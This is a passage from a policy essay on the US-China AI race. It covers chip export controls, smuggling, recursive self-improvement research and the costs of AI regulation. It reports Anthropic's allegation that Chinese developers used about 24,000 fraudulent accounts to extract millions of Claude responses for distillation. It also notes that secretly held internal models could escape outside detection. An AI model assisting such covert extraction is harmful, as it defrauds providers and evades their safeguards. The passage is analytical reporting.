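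Opponents argue that the controls push China to use chips more efficiently and to build its own industry. Jin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the first claim. They counted how often developers copied open-source AI projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by one copy a week for every seven projects linked to China, compared with one for every 83 linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards compressing models and running them cheaply.

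Jin and colleagues call this an association, and it could have other causes. Chinese companies released many popular models in the same years, and the state was already promoting open-source software. Copying of a project is also weak evidence of how good the resulting models are. Many efficient methods are published, so American developers can apply them with seven times as much compute. If scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive, the United States may get some of the benefit.

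US export controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. During 2025, Huawei passed Nvidia as the leading source of new computing power in China, at least on paper. It expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

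Huawei has grown because of Beijing's own policy as well as the controls. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out so that companies would buy Chinese ones. Beijing wants independence whether or not American chips are for sale, which weakens the argument, made by David Sacks and Nvidia, that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology.

Both sides can be right, since Huawei can sell 60% more and still fall further behind Nvidia. Over the period that matters for today's lead, the controls have held China back more than they have helped it. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's AI compute has shrunk. Tencent president Martin Lau told analysts that November's rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. This could change over ten years or more, because if China's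 chip industry caught up, the US would lose the main source of its advantage.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls would have a larger effect if they were harder to evade. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate's range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

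Even the highest estimate of smuggled chips is less than a third of what Google owns. Smuggling therefore has little effect on the national totals, but it matters a great deal to Chinese developers because a few tens of thousands of the best chips at one laboratory could be enough for a competitive model.

The Indian Express also describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models that found numerical patterns suggesting their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, the developers used those chips, but not necessarily smuggled ones. They could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia, which until November 2026 many lawyers thought was legal.

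Chinese companies may have gained more computing power by renting it than by buying licensed chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China were running at about $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because some of the lost sales would have served customers who weren't Chinese. Nvidia expects no loss, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips. If Nvidia is right, the rule will move computing power away from Chinese companies without costing Nvidia much.

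### How capability spreads

American developers reach each level of capability first because of their advantage in chips. Chinese developers follow soon after because much of the cost of building a frontier model goes into finding out what works, and they can learn a lot of that from the leader.

Published research and visible results help competitors catch up. A developer that sees a competitor's new model knows that the capability is possible and often has a good idea of how to get it. OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 in September 2024, showing that a model improves at hard problems when its training rewards long chains of reasoning, but it did not publish the method. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle, and published a detailed paper. Secrecy about methods can slow this kind of learning, but a company can't hide what a product does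 once it is on sale.

Anyone can study an open-weight model's design and continue its training. Jin and colleagues found that outsiders' best adaptations repeatedly match or beat the original release, especially among small models. Meta's Llama models once gave Chinese developers a good starting point. The leading American models are now closed and the best open ones are mostly Chinese, so open weights do more to spread capability among Chinese companies than from the United States to China. A breakthrough at DeepSeek can reach Moonshot and Zhipu within weeks.

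**Distillation.** A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Either way, it gets examples of skilled work without first discovering how to produce them.

OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that the practice was continuing. That same month, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic cited internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but it has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It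 also competes with all three companies and wants tighter chip controls.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. In material published alongside its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but conceded that their data came partly from the web, which by then contained plenty of text written by OpenAI's models. The denial does not cover later models or the exchanges with Claude.

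It is harder to establish how much distillation helps than whether it happens. Sixteen million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would come to 32 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. The exchanges could not replace that basic training, but they could be very useful in the later stages, when a model learns to write software or use tools from a much smaller set of good examples.

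scaling01 looked for a sign of distillation in the scores and found that the fastest Chinese developers had improved more quickly than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. The analyst did not think much of this evidence. Catching up is easier than leading, the index tests skills that are easy to train for, and choosing the two fastest-growing Chinese companies biases the result.

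Distillation also can't start until the follower has access to the stronger model. Anthropic made Mythos Preview much harder to distill by withholding it from the public. A company that released its models later would give up some revenue but might keep its lead longer.

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. The movement between the two countries that Wang describes mostly helps the United States, though researchers who return to China bring back experience of how American laboratories work.

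Stealing a finished model would be the quickest way to catch up. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on a few laptop drives at one byte per parameter. A thief would get all the model's capability at once, but would still need chips to run it and would not learn how to build the next one. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of a different kind of theft, taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

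**Falling cost.** The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year as developers find better methods and data, and the cost of running a model falls too. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Falling costs give a follower a way to catch up without copying anything, as long as it also learns the better methods.

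### How late a follower should arrive

Simple arithmetic shows how much of the measured lag falling cost could explain. Suppose the leader trains a model today with all its compute, and the follower has one-seventh as much. The follower has to wait until better methods have cut the compute needed to one-seventh. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

*t* = log 7 / log *r*.

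The table also shows what happens if the follower has only one-fourteenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with one-seventh | Wait with one-fourteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months | 29 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 18 months |
| 16 times | 8 months | 11 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 8 months |

The rate at which the compute needed for a given performance falls is very uncertain. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that this compute requirement had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. Later estimates range from about sixfold to 60-fold a year, partly because some also count improvements in training data.

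Chinese developers' measured lag in late 2026 was six to seven months. To explain so short a lag on its own, the compute needed to reach a given capability would have to fall by a factor of 28 to 49 each year. That is within the range of the estimates but near the top. If the true factor is closer to three or six, Chinese developers are reaching that capability many months earlier than their compute would allow, and distillation, smuggling or something else must account for the difference.

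The most doubtful of the calculation's assumptions is that national compute totals can stand in for the compute used in individual training runs. No developer uses a whole country's chips. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, and those developers use much of their share for experiments and serving customers. A Chinese company that put most of its chips into one run could bring the gap with an American run well below seven to one.

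Epoch's estimates for individual models suggest this has not happened so far. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, though the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on the ECI.

Another pair of models is harder to explain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May with the same ECI score and about an eighth of the training compute. For a general trend in efficiency to be the whole explanation, the compute needed to reach a given score would have to fall by a factor of about 4,000 a year, a rate nobody believes. Perhaps Anthropic used more compute than it had to, or DeepSeek learned from American models.

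The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. If it instead tripled every year, the wait would drop from 21 months to 11 if the amount needed falls threefold a year, and from 13 months to eight if it falls sixfold. Growth in China's own compute could therefore bring even the lower estimates fairly close to the measured lag.

The last assumption is that both sides learn the better methods at the same time. If American developers keep their methods secret, the follower learns them later.

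### Which of these factors governments control

Going by the table, tighter chip controls that doubled the American advantage in compute from seven to 14 times would add almost eight months to the wait if the compute needed falls threefold a year. At the rates that would explain the measured lag, they would add only two to two and a half months. Controls can lengthen the lead, but each extra month requires a larger increase in the compute gap than the last. They may be more valuable for limiting how many copies of a model China can run.

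The American government's influence is most direct over chip exports, permits for power stations and grid connections, and visas for researchers. It could also require developers to protect their models against theft and check who their customers are, which would make distillation harder. It has little influence over how fast training gets cheaper, and none over what rivals learn simply by seeing that something works. Beijing decides how much to spend on Huawei and whether to let American chips in.

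Of the policies that protect the lead, only quick permits fit the usual idea of innovation-first policy. Chip controls, customer checks and security requirements all put new duties on American companies. Several of these measures also reduce the companies' sales, so companies are unlikely to do as much voluntarily as the national interest in a lead would require.

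## Whether AI that builds AI could make a short lead permanent

Chinese developers have trailed American ones by roughly half a year since 2023. How much that lead matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement. If stronger models speed up AI research, the leader may pull away, as Aschenbrenner expects; otherwise, the follower stays the same amount of time behind.

### How much capability fits into eight months

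METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For software tasks, scaling01 puts the doubling time at about four months. The leader's time horizon divided by the follower's is then

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time).

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leader. The time horizon, or the length of tasks AI systems can handle, doubles every four months, so the leader's systems can handle tasks 4 times as long. If AI sped up research until the time horizon doubled every two months, the same eight-month lead would let the leader's systems handle tasks 16 times as long.

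| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 3 times | 10 times | 91 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

A constant lag in time can therefore mean a growing gap in capability. Even if the doubling time stays at four months, a leader at 16 hours and a follower at 4 hours will be at 64 and 16 hours eight months later, so the difference grows from 12 hours to 48. If the doubling time shortens while the lag stays the same, the ratio between leader and follower grows too.

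These ratios are rough because the measure is near its upper limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most that METR's tasks can measure.

### What makes the lag itself grow

The follower's lag, measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same gains. Suppose both countries gain 14 ECI points a year, with the follower eight months behind, and AI then doubles the leader's pace. For the next eight months, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so the lag stays at eight months. Over the same period, the gap in capability doubles from about 9 points to 19.

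If the follower's own models speed up its research just as much once they reach that level, the lag stays at eight months. If the follower instead continues at 14 points a year, the lag grows by one month every two months, reaching 14 months after a year.

A follower with equally good models could still be slower if it had fewer chips to run them on. The United States has about seven times China's compute, so it could run more AI systems as researchers, and this advantage would matter more as AI did more of the research. This is the best reason to expect the lag to grow, though it has little to do with which country built such systems first.

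### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates AI's role in its research from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic did the rating itself, using Slack messages and other internal documents.

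If the 26% of the work took no time at all and everything else went at its old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), because the remaining work limits the total speed-up (Amdahl's law). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A larger speed-up would have to come from work that Claude shares with people, and the index doesn't measure how much faster that work goes.

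In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company treats two years of progress in one year as a threshold for stricter security and monitoring, and it invited METR to check whether it had reached that threshold.

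METR published its answer on 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by METR's best estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace did double, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old one, just below Anthropic's threshold. The August finding of no doubling may therefore be nearly out of date.

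METR's report is more independent than Anthropic's index, but outsiders can't check its most important step. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

The public scores offer a partial check on METR's range. On the ECI, as listed by Epoch AI, Anthropic's models gained 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 a year. They gained almost 16 more in the eight months to Claude Fable 5, or 22 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The ratio is 1.4 if the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks later and scored slightly lower. Both ratios fall within METR's range.

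But Anthropic was also catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and Claude Fable 5 held the record. Epoch AI finds that the frontier as a whole has advanced at a steady rate since September 2024. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year (25 with Mythos Preview), Zhipu 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot 14 each. Anthropic seems to have sped up, while OpenAI was improving no faster than Zhipu and Moonshot.

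OpenAI's evidence is all self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

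OpenAI gave newer figures in a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. The tools are clearly valuable, but none of these figures measures how much sooner the next model arrives.

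Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The October success rates, which came out after his essay, weaken that point, although they may not cover the same tasks. Epoch AI's straight line is better evidence for his doubt. If coding had been the main thing holding research back, the line should have bent upwards during a year in which agents went from helping with the laboratories' coding to doing much of it.

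### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling of speed matters much less if it happens only once. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep speeding up with no additional people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic loop, a more capable model makes research more productive, research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next model more capable. The loop sustains itself if

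(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 for the last term, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

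Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in Claude's score has been adding about 9% to engineers' productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to nothing in early 2025, and Claude's score had risen 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The researchers think the engineers overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower.

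This puts the loop below the threshold, but the result is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably helped more than the first ones.

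Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That finding doesn't settle whether the acceleration will last. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues describe how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt" that would, for a while, look just like the start of an explosion. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling.

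Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubling of overall progress understates how much AI is helping. AI speeds up the research work but doesn't add chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the work itself must have sped up by far more than double. Linch considers this alarming, but it also means that the next doubling would need another, probably larger, increase in research work.

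### From a faster leader to a permanent lead

Suppose the loop does pass the threshold. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, guessed that software accounted for about half of recent AI progress and that AI able to automate research fully might make software progress ten times as fast (Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*). If the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. A time horizon that now doubles every four months would then double about every three weeks, and a leader six and a half months ahead would handle tasks almost 500 times as long as its rival could.

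This would be an enormous advantage, but it would not be permanent by itself. The threshold depends on how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others, not on how many chips a country owns. A follower whose research responds in the same way would also take off, later and more slowly. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to stop the follower before then, by force or by controlling something the follower can't do without.

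A limited supply of chips could also keep the leader from getting that far ahead, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips could not run ten times as many experiments. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Getting more chips running may be slow, since local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

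However, a shortage of compute would slow China more than the United States. The shortage makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but if AI research speeds up only moderately, the country with more chips gains more from the speedup.

The loop also takes time to complete. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. Developers have to train the better model, test it and put it to work. If this takes three months, a leader with a six-month lead gets only two rounds of improvement before the follower reaches the point where the leader started.

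Progress may be narrow as well. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these skills than across all skills. A country could then be years ahead in writing efficient code but only months ahead in most of what an army or a hospital needs.

Followers can use or copy whatever the leader releases. A model that speeds up American research will also speed up Chinese research if Chinese developers can get access to it. Chinese developers also have good tools of their own. The day after its release, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill helps researchers run more experiments on scarce chips.

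Leaders could respond by keeping their best systems to themselves, since a company can use a model as a researcher without selling access to it. This is already happening to some extent. METR's data included scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly because it might help competitors.

A company that keeps its best models secret loses revenue, though, and may lose customers to competitors who release theirs. Secret models can also still be stolen. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, so the models were in constant use across the company. Someone who stole such a model could use it to do research as well as offer it as a product. A rival government that suspected a secret breakthrough might also resort to sabotage before the lead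 became decisive.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has sped up research at one company. This is some reason to think a lead of months matters more than it seems, but it is far from showing that whoever is ahead now will stay ahead.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

The most direct test is how long each country takes to make the same gain in capability. On Epoch AI's scores, Chinese developers went from 146 points to 157 in a little over eight months, between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3. American developers had taken ten to eleven months, so China's lag was shrinking up to July 2026.

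American developers took three to four months to advance from Kimi K3's level to Claude Fable 5's. To match that pace, Chinese developers had to reach Fable 5's level by about mid-November. They seem to have missed that date, though a delay of a month or two is within the scores' margin of error. If later advances also take Chinese developers longer than they took American developers, and by a larger margin each time, the lead is compounding.

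Progress at the American frontier would also have to keep speeding up. A rate that rises every few months at several companies would suggest a self-sustaining loop, while a steady rate above Epoch's 14 points a year would be a one-time gain. The evidence would be stronger if the rate rose while a company's compute and staff stayed the same. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

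Outsiders would also need to know how far internal models are ahead of public ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic has proposed three measures that other laboratories could reproduce with outside checks (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chinese laboratories would have to publish the same figures before anyone could tell whether AI was speeding up American research more than Chinese research. Until then, outsiders have to wait for Chinese models to reach each American level, so they might not learn that the lead had begun to compound until half a year or more after it happened.

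## Whether lighter regulation produces the lead

The United States leads in AI, and federal law puts few duties on the companies that build it. American developers also have more chips, money and top researchers than anyone else. Those advantages could explain the lead by themselves, although advocates of innovation-first policy often attribute it to light regulation.

### Comparing countries and administrations

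American developers have led since 2023, both under Biden, who introduced AI rules by executive order that year, and under Trump, who revoked the order in January 2025. The pace of frontier progress on Epoch AI's index did not visibly change when the order ended, though it should have risen if the order had been holding developers back.

The US lead over China grew during 2025, from between one and four months in January to about seven months in November. But the American models that Chinese developers were matching in November had come out in March and April, too soon after the repeal for it to have helped much. Washington had also tightened restrictions on chip sales to China in April.

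Trump had few binding rules to remove. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 operations, so even that model, released in August 2025, would have fallen below the 10^26 threshold for Biden's reporting requirements. Regulation was already light under Biden and only slightly lighter under Trump, so comparing the two administrations can't show what a heavy law would do. Advocates of innovation-first policy can reasonably argue that companies invested so much because they didn't expect such a law.

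China is the closest follower, although it puts more requirements on public AI services than the United States does. Abiri reports that 11 companies had cleared the filing process within a month of China's 2023 rules taking effect, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025. A country can evidently stay about half a year behind the frontier while requiring filings and security assessments. But the Chinese rules mostly concern the content public services may produce and do not restrict research. Regulation that slows every attempt may also delay a leader more than a follower, because the leader has to try many approaches that fail, while the follower can copy one that works.

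Light regulation is not enough to produce a frontier developer. Britain has put off a comprehensive AI law, partly because ministers feared scaring away investors, yet it has no developer of its own near the frontier, since Google owns London-based DeepMind. Britain also has a much smaller economy and far fewer chips, so its position doesn't show that light regulation is useless.

Advocates more often cite Europe, which has stricter rules and is further behind. But the EU's AI Act is too recent to have caused the gap. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, when European developers had already trailed for years. The Act also covers American companies that sell in Europe.

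Older European laws could have done damage, but Europe is also short of capital and compute. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. It also reports 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, compared with 11 European ones. Countries outside the United States and China together have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute.

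Regulation may be one reason for the shortage of capital. If so, the shortage is not a completely separate explanation.

### Evidence from other kinds of regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jia and colleagues compared the change in European venture deals with the change in American ones, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved together (a method called difference-in-differences). The monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to American ventures, and the amount invested fell by 13.15%. For European investors, the number fell by 12.98% and the amount by 4.50%, but neither fall was statistically significant. New and data-related companies lost the most. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the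 decline.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2021 paper by three of the same economists, reported that European companies raised money less often and in smaller amounts after the law took effect. The law's passage two years earlier had much less effect. The Data Catalyst Institute, which has funded two of the economists, put the fall at 26.1% in the number of deals per month and 33.8% in average deal size.

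The method can exaggerate the damage to Europe because it compares Europe with America. Suppose each has 100 deals, and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 and America 110, so the gap is 20 even though Europe lost only ten. An American who cares mainly about staying ahead might still consider the gap the relevant number.

Even the larger estimates explain less than half of Europe's shortage of capital. Together, DCI's two figures imply that investment fell by about half. Reversing that drop would raise European venture investment from 0.2% of GDP to roughly 0.4%, still well below the American 0.7%.

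These results apply only loosely to frontier AI. GDPR restricted the personal data that many start-ups used to make money, and it made foreign investors unsure how European authorities would interpret the law. American AI companies raise much larger sums, often from investors who know American law well, and a safety-testing rule does not take away their main source of revenue. Europe's experience is a better guide to what a badly explained rule could do to new companies.

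*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of available apps to GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and reports that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law kept out good apps as well as bad ones. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* from the NBER, an American economic research organisation.

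GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, wherever they are based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes in the app market around the same time could therefore have inflated their estimate. They also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had built. These shares look much smaller than the falls measured in the app store, but the survey counted developers rather than apps and missed developers who had already left the business.

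The findings are most relevant to products built on top of AI models, where many small developers can try out ideas cheaply. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and compliance costs are unlikely to drive half of them out. But OpenAI and Anthropic were once small, and if a rule stopped the next such company from starting, the effect on the lead might not appear for years.

Comparing countries is difficult partly because innovative countries may be less inclined to regulate heavily. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, avoids this problem by comparing firms within France. A French firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, which makes a successful invention less valuable to it. In the study's data,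 the share of innovative firms drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand in export markets rose, firms of that size increased their innovation much less than others did.

Using these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits. They estimate that this reduces France's total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

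The loss came entirely from incremental patents. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has more reason to aim for a breakthrough, because it wants an invention big enough to justify the extra duties. If AI developers behaved the same way, rules might slow small improvements without preventing major ones. However, the paper also cites a cross-country study by Griffith and Macartney that found the opposite, with job protection reducing radical but not incremental innovation.

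The French result suggests a risk for AI, because many AI laws also have thresholds. A smaller developer might keep its training runs just below the level at which stricter duties begin, but a company can't do that for long if it wants to build the best model in the world.

The Porter hypothesis holds that a well-designed environmental rule can lead firms to innovations that earn or save them more than compliance costs. Sceptics reply that firms would already have made any profitable change. The evidence still conflicted after two decades of research, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*.

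Abiri relies on this hypothesis and argues that Tesla came out of California's zero-emission vehicle rules. He cites *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017), which only partly supports him. This review of the research found that environmental rules encourage clean innovation, and that the harm to trade, jobs and productivity is small compared with general trends. But it concluded that the benefits of this innovation do not appear to outweigh the costs for the regulated firms.

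By analogy, AI safety rules would probably encourage better testing and security. Such improvements could be valuable, but they would do little for the American lead on the capability benchmarks that CAISI and Epoch use.

### What AI rules cost a frontier developer

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

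Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act vary widely. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put it at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment in a model, for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The estimate assumes the duties in the European Parliament's draft, which were the strictest then under discussion and differ from the final ones. The Future Society used the low figures to argue for tougher rules, so it had a reason to welcome a low estimate.

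*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) puts compliance costs much higher, citing estimates of up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure comes from a 2021 study. The proposed EU AI Act then had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so the figure is of little use for estimating a frontier model's compliance costs.

The earlier formula for a follower's delay can also convert these costs into time. Suppose compliance uses up a share *s* of a developer's budget, so the developer buys that much less compute. It can reach the same capability once better methods have made up for the missing compute, which takes

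*t* = log(1 / (1 − *s*)) / log *r*

years, where *r* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

| Compliance cost as a share of budget | Delay if compute needed falls 3 times a year | Delay if it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 1.34% | 4 days | 3 days |
| 17% | 62 days | 38 days |

Under The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs, an American developer's lead of six to seven months would shrink by less than a week. Under the 17% figure, it would shrink by one to two months, which is substantial, but that figure comes from a different kind of system. The calculation leaves out the time that senior researchers spend on compliance, which may be harder to replace than money.

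California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower than the EU law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

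As a rough test, suppose a company hired 50 people at $400,000 a year each to comply with the two state laws. The total of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million threshold, which is more than a minor expense. But Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS. That is an average of up to $80 billion each, and $20 million is 0.025% of $80 billion.

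A rule that makes developers wait before releasing a model could delay them much more than any of this paperwork. If every American model had to wait 30 days, the length of the voluntary review window that Trump introduced in June 2026, the public lead would shrink by a month. The 90-day wait in the earlier draft would shrink it by three months, or nearly half. The loss would not grow with each model, though, because developers can work on the next model while they wait. Later releases would also delay Chinese developers' start on distillation.

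A rule that slowed the research itself would do more damage over time. If American AI research slowed by 5.7%, the French estimate for innovation in general, American developers would lose about 0.7 months of progress every year. A lead of six and a half months would last a little over nine years if Chinese developers kept up their pace, and longer if they slowed too because they had less American work to learn from. None of the EU, California or New York duties obviously slows research by that much, but a licensing system that required permission before each large training run might.

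### Conflicting laws and small developers

Many companies worry more about following dozens of laws than about the cost of any one of them. If two states define a reportable incident differently, a company may need two reporting procedures. If the states require a system to disclose different things, the company has to build two versions or follow the stricter rule everywhere.

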